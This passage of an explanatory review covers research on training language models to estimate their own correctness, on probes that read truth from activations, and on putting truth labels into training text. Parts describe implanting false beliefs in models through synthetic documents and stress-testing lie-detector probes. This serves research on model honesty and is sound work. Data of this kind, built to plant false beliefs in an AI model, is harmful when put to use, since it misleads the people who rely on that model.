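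On multiple-choice questions, even Probe did better than prompting an untuned model for its confidence. Open-ended questions were harder, and good results required adjusting the language model itself. On these questions, the best untuned model had a much lower AUROC than the weakest fine-tuned one, LLaMA-2 7B. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often the answers agreed. This method gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities but separated correct answers from incorrect ones poorly.

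Fine-tuning can change a model more than the developer intends, so Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model. The full loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \kappa \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, m) + \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, m)\Big], \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_0 + p_\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to possible next words in the answer, and $m$ is their average. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two models agree. Averaged over the six models, it reduced expected calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108. AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716, so the penalty mainly made the stated probabilities more accurate and barely improved how the models ranked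 their answers.

Kapoor and colleagues taught models to estimate how reliable their answers were. On open-ended questions, about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods and were almost as useful as 20,000. More examples continued to help, but the gains became smaller after about 5,000. Otero expected to need a few million labels, but the tasks differ, since Kapoor and colleagues mostly used questions with settled answers.

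The labels also took much less work to produce than a fact-checker's verdicts, because they came from answer keys and nobody had to investigate each answer. A program compared multiple-choice answers with the key, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did the same for open-ended ones. To check GPT-3.5, some of the researchers graded answers in five subjects. GPT-3.5's estimates of the share of correct answers differed from theirs by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 points in anatomy and in mathematics. Training evidently worked despite some errors in the labels.

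### What the models learned from the grades

A model could predict its own mistakes by learning which questions it tends to get wrong, without examining its answers. If it usually fails at chemistry, it can give every chemistry answer a low probability of being correct. Kapoor and colleagues tested for this by replacing the answers in the training data with incorrect options while keeping the original labels, so that the labels contained information only about the questions. A model trained on this data did about as well as Probe, but significantly worse than one trained on the real answers. Part of the skill therefore came from recognising difficult questions, and the rest depended on the answers.

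Predicting whether an answer was correct did not seem to require special access to the model's own workings. Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Classifiers that used other models' general-purpose numerical summaries of the text were about as good as Probe. "Knowing what they don't know" may be a misleading description, because a trained model may be judging its own answer much as it would judge anyone else's.

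The training also carried over to new kinds of questions. The models did about as well on social science, which was almost absent from their training data, as on other subjects. Models trained on multiple-choice questions could grade open-ended answers if the training had adjusted the language model, but models trained with Probe could not.

On programming tasks, LoRA + Prompt raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.80 for LLaMA-2 7B and from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B. Mistral's calibration error fell from 0.70 to 0.21, but LLaMA's rose from 0.41 to 0.46. LLaMA solved only 3.2 per cent of the tasks, so its probabilities were much too high even though it had become better at ranking its answers.

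### Truthful answers on new subjects

Training on true answers can also change what a model writes. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the model Alpaca to produce the true answers to 80 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions and tested it on the rest. They used truth labels to select the answers but left the labels out of the training examples. They also trained versions on false answers and on ordinary trivia, and measured the share of truthful answers these versions gave on TruthfulQA and on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BigBench.

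| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, rated by GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, rated by people | BigBench, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Trivia | 24% | 15% | 45% |

Training on true answers helped even when the researchers left whole categories of question out of the training data. Training on trivia did not help, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions. Training on 20 per cent of TruthfulQA, or about 160 questions, worked as well as training on 80 per cent.

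The gain from true answers was much smaller on BigBench, at only 5 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Much of the improvement on TruthfulQA may therefore have come from that collection's style, and Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer there. False answers did lower the BigBench score substantially, which suggests that some tendency to answer truthfully or falsely carries over between collections. The table also shows a weakness in GPT-judge. The gain from true answers on TruthfulQA was 35 points by its scores but 26 by human ratings.

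Joshi and colleagues explain the transfer with what they call a truthful persona. Writers who are reliable on one subject are often reliable on others, and may share features such as a formal style. A model that has learned this pattern from its pretraining text could become more truthful on many subjects after a few examples.

One experiment tested whether a model can learn a truthful persona from its training text, using small models trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, and the equations came from imaginary authors who differed in how often they used the true meaning. When some authors were reliable on every operation, the model predicted that a reliable author would use the true meaning of an operation that author had never used before. When each author was reliable on a different set of operations, the model showed no such pattern.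 The experiment shows that a truthful persona can arise from training text, but not whether Alpaca relied on one or on simpler cues.

### Confidence in new fields and new tasks

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained newer models to state their confidence in numbers. They sampled ten answers from the model for each training question and counted how often the most common one appeared. They then used answer keys to convert this count into a target probability. For example, if answers that a model gave eight times out of ten were right 60 per cent of the time, the target for those answers would be 0.6.

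The training data covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 and its calibration error fell by 0.57. The model became better at recognising its mistakes, but the accuracy of its answers did not change significantly.

The gains were smaller in new fields. The researchers also trained a version to choose which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly.

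| Test set | AUROC: untuned | AUROC: confidence training | AUROC: both tasks | Calibration error: untuned | Calibration error: confidence training | Calibration error: both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

On TruthfulQA, the model ranked its answers better after training, but its stated probabilities became less accurate. A developer would need some labelled examples from each new field to check whether the probabilities are still reliable there.

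Training a model to give good probabilities did not reliably make it better at choosing between two questions, or vice versa. Training on both tasks helped GPT-4.1-mini with both. For Llama 3.1 70B, it improved the stated probabilities but led to worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone. This limited transfer suggests that the labels did not simply give the models access to a general sense of what they know.

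### Small trained judges and large untuned models

A small judge costs less to run than a leading commercial model, so developers have a reason to train one even if the larger model is equally good. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether answers to TruthfulQA questions were correct, using 1,156 training examples. These came from 578 labelled answers, each of which appeared twice with different explanations.

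| Judge | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labelled answers | 0.945 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on labelled answers and matched pairs | 0.977 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, untuned | 0.737 |
| GPT 5.6, untuned | 0.857 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, untuned | 0.906 |

The matched pairs were meant to stop the judge from learning irrelevant features. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another answer to the same question with the opposite label but a similar style and length. A different model checked the new answer, and Qwen3-8B then learned to pick the correct answer in each pair.

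The small judge clearly won, but its prompt included a reference answer, so the test mainly measured whether it could tell if two answers agreed, not how well it judges truth unaided. Chandak and colleagues found that grading mathematics answers is much easier with a reference answer. They measured agreement with the correct grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with a reference answer.

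Zangooei and colleagues also split the data by answer rather than by question, so the same question could appear in training with its correct answer and in the test with its incorrect one. Matched pairs may have reduced the judge's reliance on style, but the researchers did not test it on questions from another collection.

They also trained a judge to detect hallucinations, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.996 on answers from the dataset HaluEval. That score may partly reflect answer length, which is a strong clue on its own. According to Namjoo and colleagues, the hallucinated answers in HaluEval's question-answering part average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The trained judges are probably worth using for a fixed task with examples like those in their training data, but their scores are weak evidence that a few hundred labels would let a small model judge new claims better than GPT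 5.6.

### Whether few labels mean existing knowledge

The small training sets suggest that the models learned something simple, which could be a way to report knowledge they already had or just a tendency to rate answers that begin with "No" as more likely to be true. A thousand graded answers cannot teach the facts of 57 subjects, so any facts that a model uses to grade answers in those subjects must come mostly from pretraining. But a classifier can beat guessing without using such facts. The six-feature classifier did so comfortably, and it needed to learn only seven numbers, a weight for each feature and a constant.

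The rival explanation is a serious problem for the gains on TruthfulQA, where style predicts the labels and training on true answers barely helped with other misconceptions. It is less convincing for Kapoor and colleagues' results. Their models trained on one group of datasets and improved on another. The models also wrote the open-ended answers themselves, so test writers' habits could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Some of the skill came from recognising difficult questions, but much of the rest plausibly came from what the models already knew.

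Steyvers and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the models already had useful information. They trained another version of GPT-4.1-mini to report its raw consistency, without using answer keys to convert it into a probability. This version separated correct answers from incorrect ones just as well, so using answer keys had not measurably improved that ability. Using answer keys improved the model's calibration. Without them, its calibration error on academic questions was 0.31 instead of 0.05, because the model was more consistent than it was accurate.

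A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. If it has learned a popular misconception, it may repeat it ten times out of ten, and training on consistency alone would then teach it to state the misconception with full confidence. A developer needs a label from outside the model to correct such an answer.

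## Reading truth from a model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Training a probe doesn't change the language model, so the probe helps show what information the model already contained.

### How a probe learns from truth labels

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". For their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure works as follows:

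1. Feed each labelled statement to the model without changing any of its parameters.
2. Choose one of the model's 32 layers and record its activations at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole statement. This gives 4,096 numbers per statement.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each of those numbers so that their weighted sum predicts the label.
4. Record the activations of new statements at the same point and score them with the same weights.

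If a statement's activations are $h$, the probe's probability that it is true is

$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the training statements, $w$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, as for a claim classifier. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because moving the activations in that direction raises the probability.

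Suppose a layer had only two activations. True statements in the training data cluster around (1, 2) and false ones around (−1, −2), so the average of the two clusters is (0, 0). If training produces the weights (0.4, 0.8), a typical true statement scores $0.4 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2$, which $\sigma$ converts to a probability of 0.88. A typical false statement scores −2 and gets 0.12. A new statement with activations (0.5, 1) scores 1 and gets 0.73.

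Some researchers use a simpler "mass-mean" probe, which finds the direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe and reports that logistic regression was one of the two most accurate. All four worked best on the model's middle layers.

### Why a probe adds no knowledge

If the training statements never mention Dortmund, the probe's weights contain nothing about where Dortmund is. So if the probe classifies "The city of Dortmund is in Germany" as true and "The city of Dortmund is in Greece" as false, the information about Dortmund must have come from the language model. Fine-tuning doesn't support the same conclusion, because it changes the model's own parameters and could store facts from the labelled statements there.

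What the model has learned, including its mistakes, therefore limits a probe's accuracy. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implanted false facts in models through either the prompt or further training. Probes trained on general knowledge tended to classify the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false.

### Reversed verdicts on negated statements

Poulis and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 1,116 statements about cities, none containing "not". From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC fell to about zero, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. The probes in the middle layers classified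 the negated statements well.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first activation is higher for true statements of both kinds, while the second is higher for true ordinary statements but lower for true negated ones. True negated statements then lie around (1, −2) and false negated ones around (−1, 2). With the weights (0.4, 0.8), a typical true negated statement scores $0.4 - 1.6 = -1.2$, so the probe gives it a 0.23 probability of being true, and it gives a typical false one 0.77. The probe therefore misclassifies typical negated statements, even though it classified typical training statements correctly.

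In a later layer, the first activation might differ more between true and false statements, so that true ordinary statements lie around (2, 1) and true negated ones around (2, −1). Training on ordinary statements might then give the weights (0.8, 0.4). A true negated statement now scores 1.2 and gets a probability of 0.77, so the verdict is right.

Poulis and colleagues found much the same change inside Llama. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the direction that works for both kinds of statement accounted for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the second direction was stronger. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler studied layer 12 in 2024 and concluded that models represent truth in two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues argue that the 2024 study measured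 the model partway through its processing.

A developer can also avoid the problem by including negated statements in the training data. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a direction fitted to both affirmative and negated statements, which separated true from false perfectly within each kind. On 200 held-out statements, its median AUROC across 15 models was 0.96, but at a threshold that kept false alarms to 1 per cent, it detected only half of the statements it was meant to detect.

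### From one kind of truth to another

Negation changes one word. A useful probe would also have to work on different subjects and different kinds of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
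- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- Ethical: judgements on whether an action is wrong, such as telling a jury the correct information.

Probes trained on one of five kinds of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that kind and also did well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

One probe did far worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Its training data came with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A user who gives that instruction expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled the false statements honest and the true ones lies. The probe therefore learned to give high scores to false statements, which explains much of its failure.

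When the researchers trained a single probe on all their data, including data on several kinds of lying, it performed well in every domain. They conclude that a model contains some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. However, the joint probe must respond partly to context rather than to truth alone, because a true statement counts as honest in most of the data but as a lie in the "dishonest person" data. The probe was also trained on labelled examples from every domain, so its success does not show that it would work in a new one.

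Researchers disagree about how to interpret directions that look unrelated. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the truth directions for different tasks are almost at right angles, and takes this to explain why probes fail to transfer. Ying and colleagues object that the usual measure of angle, cosine similarity, gives all activations equal importance, although most of them hardly vary. They weight each direction by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test data, which records how much the activations vary and how far they vary together:

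$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}}$$

Two probes can rank nearly all statements alike even when their ordinary cosine similarity suggests that they give opposite verdicts. This happens with the weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) if the first activation has a variance of 10,000, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The ordinary similarity is then −0.98, but the weighted similarity is 0.98. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary one.

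Statements that take several steps to check are harder. The next table gives some of Poulis and colleagues' results from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52" | Plain, negated and paired facts about cities | 0.96 |
| How many of two cities are in a country | How many of five cities are in a country | 0.57 |
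| How many of five cities are in a country | New statements of the same kind | 0.82 |
| Two-step sums | Three-step sums | Below 0.65 |

The first row is striking because arithmetic and geography share almost no vocabulary. The failures are harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the counting questions, and it may not have computed the answer by the time it reached the full stop. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts became almost unrelated to those found without the question, and probes trained without it did much worse at some layers.

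A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. To test whether a model does, Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along various truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers. The general direction slightly reduced that preference, so the direction that works best for detecting falsehoods may work poorly for preventing them.

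### Many datasets, few examples from each

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether more varied labels would produce a more general probe. They first trained a probe for LLaMA2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA alone. The probe correctly classified 82 per cent of new TruthfulQA answers but only 54 per cent of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50. Full fine-tuning on the same data did little better on the other datasets, at 57 per cent.

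They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other types. Five of the eight involve summarising articles or choosing a sensible ending for a passage, which is rather different from judging whether a claim is true. The last column therefore averages their results for only the three question-answering datasets.

| Method | Accuracy, all eight datasets | Accuracy, three question datasets |
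|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with a few examples | 64.8% | 69.5% |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.7% | 74.4% |

On factual questions, the probes were hardly better than asking the model directly, while fine-tuning beat asking by about 5 points. Another result suggests that fine-tuning mostly made existing information easier to read, rather than teaching the model new facts. When the researchers applied their original probes to the fine-tuned model's activations, average accuracy on the eight datasets rose to about 75 per cent. Because the probes had not been retrained, the fine-tuned model's activations must have separated correct answers from incorrect ones more clearly along the same directions.

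The variety of training tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added types of task, but ten labelled examples from each dataset (410 in total) worked about as well as 800 from each (nearly 33,000). The 410 excludes another 100 examples per dataset that the researchers used to help choose which parts of the model to read. Most of the labels came from existing answer keys, and language models wrote many of the wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence of how many fact-checkers' verdicts a probe would need.

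Later work found better transfer from a single dataset. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained small neural networks to predict from one middle layer's activations whether a model would answer a question correctly. GPT-4o labelled the model's answers by comparing them with an answer key. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training on one of four question datasets and testing on the others mostly gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93. A version that read only the question mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.88. It had no answer to judge, so part of the networks' performance comes from recognising questions the model is likely to get wrong.

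### True, false or neither

An ordinary probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even statements about things the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class, "neither". Since nobody knows exactly what a model has read, they wrote statements about invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". In tests on 16 models, ordinary probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even when they could abstain.

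Their own method trains three classifiers to recognise statements that are true, false or neither, then converts their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It also reads the activations at every word instead of only at the end. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until the word "Latvia". This method transferred to new subjects better than the others. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so evidence against a statement's truth is not always evidence that it is false.

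"Neither" here means the model lacks information, so the class has little in common with PolitiFact's Half True. The class may be even narrower than that, because all the examples contain made-up words and a probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar spellings. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the class needs testing on facts that models do not know for more natural reasons, such as facts that became public after the models were trained.

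A probe's score also doesn't necessarily measure how strongly a model believes a statement. Logistic regression gives a number between 0 and 1, but 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't read that part of the model well. Calibration on labelled statements can turn the scores into usable probabilities. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) obtained such probabilities separately for $P$, for $x$ and for "Given $x$, $P$", where $P$ and $x$ are statements, and checked whether a single set of beliefs could produce all three. The probabilities were rarely exactly consistent, but the typical correction needed was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject.

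These probabilities therefore behave roughly like degrees of belief, but they don't show how firmly a model holds a belief. Dies and colleagues measured the firmness of a belief in a statement $P$ as the share of other statements, among those the model did not reject, that left its belief in $P$ above a threshold. In 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, less firm beliefs shifted more than firmer ones with similar probabilities when a user kept challenging them.

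A degree of belief still differs from a degree of truth, because a probability of 0.5 expresses doubt, while Half True is a definite verdict. None of these probes was trained on graded labels. A developer could fit one to PolitiFact's verdicts with the ordered loss used for claim classifiers, then check whether it consistently scores Half True claims on unfamiliar subjects between the true and the false ones. Without such a test, there is no good reason to read a probe's score as the share of a claim that is accurate.

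### Truth or common opinion

A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" could learn to recognise either what is true or what people commonly say, and its training score would be the same either way. The imaginary vault raises the same problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader concern that critics raised when early probes failed on negated statements. They suspected that the probes had found features that merely accompanied truth in the training data.

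The simplest such feature is wording. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested classifiers that used only the letters and words of a statement, with no language model. On most of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark had used for an influential set of probes in 2023, these classifiers scored close to chance. They were nearly perfect on comparisons of numbers, where the wording reveals the answer. But when Garg trained them on those comparisons and tested them on translations from Spanish, their accuracy was 49 per cent. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 97 per cent on the same transfer, so wording can't explain their success.

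The probes also transferred badly in some cases. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, they classified only 7 per cent of "smaller than" statements correctly in one Llama model and 55 per cent in another. More importantly, a classifier that only counts words has no information about what people commonly believe. Beating it shows that a probe uses something the model learned in pretraining, which could be either the truth or common opinion.

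von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closer to separating the two. They tested a probe trained on plain true and false statements about cities and translations, using conversations with Llama 3.3 70B in which truth conflicted with something else:

| What conflicted with the truth | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model was more likely to give the false answer, because earlier examples had rewarded false answers | 0.98 |
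| The model was playing a character who privately believed the false answer | 0.62 |
| Only the false answer followed a formatting instruction | 0.07 |

The first result is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, because the probe was not just measuring how likely the model was to produce an answer. The last result is a serious warning, because when the model was told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the probe scored a wrong answer in square brackets above the right answer in round ones. The researchers had trained the probe on bare statements outside any conversation, so its training data had no examples that distinguished true answers from answers that followed an instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included true answers which broke an instruction, it separated true from false perfectly in all three tests.

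Making a false answer likely within one conversation is different from making it common in a model's training text. The false facts implanted in *Believe It or Not* are closer to the second case, and probes mostly classified them as true. The same might happen with a false belief that millions of people repeat, although the training text will usually include corrections too.

A more direct test would be to train a probe on ordinary facts and then give it popular misconceptions and equally popular true beliefs, all worded in the same style. If the probe labeled both as true, its output would reflect common opinion.

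## Writing truth labels into training documents

A developer can also put the label inside the text and train the model to predict that text as usual. A document might open with "Rated true" or "Rated false", or with a special tag that stands for either phrase. This method most closely matches Otero's proposal, because the same model is trained on the labels and later generates text.

A claim classifier learns to predict a label $y$ from a text $x$, so its loss is $-\log P(y \mid x)$. When the label is part of the document, the loss comes from the words instead:

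$$L = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid y, x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the words before it. The label has become a clue to the words that follow. Bayes's theorem connects the two kinds of training:

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{true})}{P(x \mid \text{false})} = \frac{P(\text{true} \mid x)}{P(\text{false} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}$$

Suppose half of the documents are labelled "Rated true" and half "Rated false", and labellers would call a certain statement true nine times out of ten. A perfectly trained model would then assign the statement nine times as much probability after "Rated true" as after "Rated false". A developer could use that ratio to judge claims, or begin each chatbot answer with "Rated true" to make accurate text more likely. But real training is far from perfect, and the label has little effect on the probability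 of most words in a document.

### Two documents about a dam

Suppose an imaginary dam at Orrin opened in 1931, and a model trains on two short documents:

- "Rated true. The Orrin dam opened in 1931."
- "Rated false. The Orrin dam opened in 1954."

After training, the model gives the right-hand year in each document a probability of 0.8, a loss of 0.22. At least two different models would fit that description:

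| Text before the year | Model that trusts "Rated true" | Model that only memorises |
|---|---|---|
| "Rated true. The Orrin dam opened in" | 1931 (0.8) | 1931 (0.8) |
| "Rated false. The Orrin dam opened in" | 1954 (0.8) | 1954 (0.8) |
| "The Orrin dam opened in" | 1931 (0.8) | 1931 (0.4) or 1954 (0.4) |

Both models have the same loss on these two documents, so training on them alone doesn't favor the model that trusts the label. Users rarely type labels, so the last row matters most. Adding "Rated true" to the question would get 1931 from either model, but that only works for subjects in the labelled documents. If unlabelled training text gave two conflicting dates for another dam, one in an engineer's report and one in a hoax, adding "Rated true" would help only if the model had learned to connect the label with reliable text in general.

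Training on only the false document could give a worse result. The model could then ignore the label, give 1954 a probability of 0.8 everywhere and still have a loss of 0.22. Including the true document prevents this, because a model that ignores the labels can't give both years a probability of 0.8 after the same words.

### Labels for words, sentences and documents

Oleg Trott proposed a version of this method on the discussion forum LessWrong. He explains in the post *Does VETLM solve AI superalignment?* that he wanted to stop models from picking up falsehoods from internet text. He would label some of that text true or false and treat the rest as unknown.

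One reader doubted that anybody could label enough text, given how much AI companies use. Trott answered that labeling a small part would be enough to teach the model the difference between true and false. However, he was assuming a future algorithm that learns from as few examples as people do, so his argument doesn't show that the same is true of current models.

The same reader objected that individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model predicts, have no truth value. In the false document about the dam, "opened" is neither true nor false. Trott replied, in *All of Oleg Trott's Comments + Replies*, that a label could come before each paragraph or sentence. He also suggested a label for mixed text, and would insert the "true" label whenever the model starts writing a new paragraph.

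The objection is correct about tokens, but it doesn't rule out the method. The label can lower the loss by helping to predict only some of the words, as it does with the year in the example. A more serious problem is that a label applies to everything after it. If a 500-word article contains one false sentence, "Rated false" also applies to the accurate ones, and the model has to work out from other documents which sentence led to the label. Labelling each sentence avoids this but takes far more work. PolitiFact's verdicts suit this method better than Ad Fontes Media's ratings of whole articles because they already apply to single claims.

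### Learning which tag to trust

The best evidence that a model can learn to trust a tag comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings of letters, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data contained questions with answers, such as when xyz was born, and definitions, which stated who xyz was. Each definition opened with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model could not know their meaning in advance.

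The training had two stages:

1. The model read definitions and questions about the same aliases, as separate documents. For 1,000 aliases, the definition had the good tag and named the person whom the questions were about. For another 1,000, it had the bad tag and named somebody else.
2. The model read definitions of 800 new aliases, half with each tag, and no questions about them. The researchers then asked it questions about these people and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition.

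In the first stage, relying on definitions with the good tag helps the model predict the answers. In the second stage it doesn't, because nothing in the new text depends on whether a definition is right. The model still answered more questions correctly about new aliases defined with the good tag. It had learned in the first stage which statements to treat as true when answering later questions. The researchers later named this effect implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned something about how to learn.

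The effect was statistically significant but small. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times with the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, and show the size of the effect only in graphs. The effect was substantially larger when they asked for the name behind an alias than when they asked about the person's life. Among Pythia models, it was first noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and in the larger versions of GPT-Neo, another open model. On a harder dataset about books and films, only the largest GPT-Neo showed it. Results for T5, a model with a different design, were unclear.

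Training on the definitions reduced the loss equally for both tags, so the model memorised the text with the bad tag just as well but used it less. The researchers suggest that, because of the first stage, learning a definition with the good tag changes the parameters in much the same direction as learning the answers to questions about it. Their measurements partly support this. They also trained probes to tell, from the model's activations during a question, which tag an alias had come with. The probes failed, so the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. The tag seems to have its effect earlier, while the model is training on the definition.

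Another variation changed how often the tags were right, which matters because human labels always contain some errors. The tags had no effect on the model when they were right only half the time. When they were right 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more strongly than true definitions with the bad one, even though it had been trained on questions and answers that showed which were true. Reliable labels could therefore make a model more likely to accept the few falsehoods that labellers mark as true.

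These experiments used artificial data in which every alias was new to the model and the questions showed which tag was reliable. Ordinary text gives weaker evidence of what is reliable. The researchers warn that a conspiracy theory could pass as reliable if enough other text agrees with it.

### Documents that say they are false

Models that already understand phrases such as "this is false" might not need the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test of this idea, skipping the first stage and using "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model's answers reflected the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when it was asked for a name, but not when it was asked for details such as the person's country.

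*Believe It or Not* (October 2025) describes a much larger test. The researchers had a language model write documents that treated a false statement as fact, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The false statements ranged from plausible, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, to blatant, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They then measured how often the model's answers agreed with the false statement. Later, they repeated the training with documents or chats openly marked as false.

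| How the researchers marked the material | Effect on the model's belief |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying that the document was meant to make models believe something false | Lower for blatant falsehoods, little or no change for others |
| The same sentence, plus a summary of which parts were false | Lower for blatant falsehoods, little or no change for others |
| A note calling it a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | No reduction except for blatant falsehoods |
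| Chats with a warning in the user's message or the model's reply | Lower for blatant falsehoods only |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend that the content was true | None for blatant falsehoods, and much lower for others on one of the tests |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend that the content was true | None for any kind of falsehood |

When asked, the models easily recognised that the marked documents were untrustworthy. But training on these documents still raised the models' belief in the plausible falsehoods about as much as training on unmarked ones did.

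The instruction to pretend worked much better, especially in chats, where it appeared in the opening instructions. When the researchers removed the instruction before testing, the model answered truthfully. They think the model had learned the falsehoods as part of a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. A developer who wants a model to read false text without believing it may therefore do better to present the text as role-play than to put a warning at the top. But this would be an odd way to handle millions of news reports, and nobody knows whether it works in pretraining, where most text isn't chat.

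The test is weaker evidence against truth labels than it first appears. All the documents about a given subject told the same false story, so the model was like one that reads only the false document about the dam. It had no documents marked as true for comparison, and no questions like those in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first stage to show that the warning mattered. The falsehood was also repeated more often than all but a few real rumours would be in a labelled dataset. In the unmarked version, the model usually came to believe the falsehood after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

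The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model absorbed statements with a bad tag less than statements with a good one, but still absorbed some of them. In the first stage, false definitions with the bad tag made its answers slightly worse than having no definitions. A label that only weakens the effect of a falsehood may not stop a model from learning it when the falsehood appears thousands of times.

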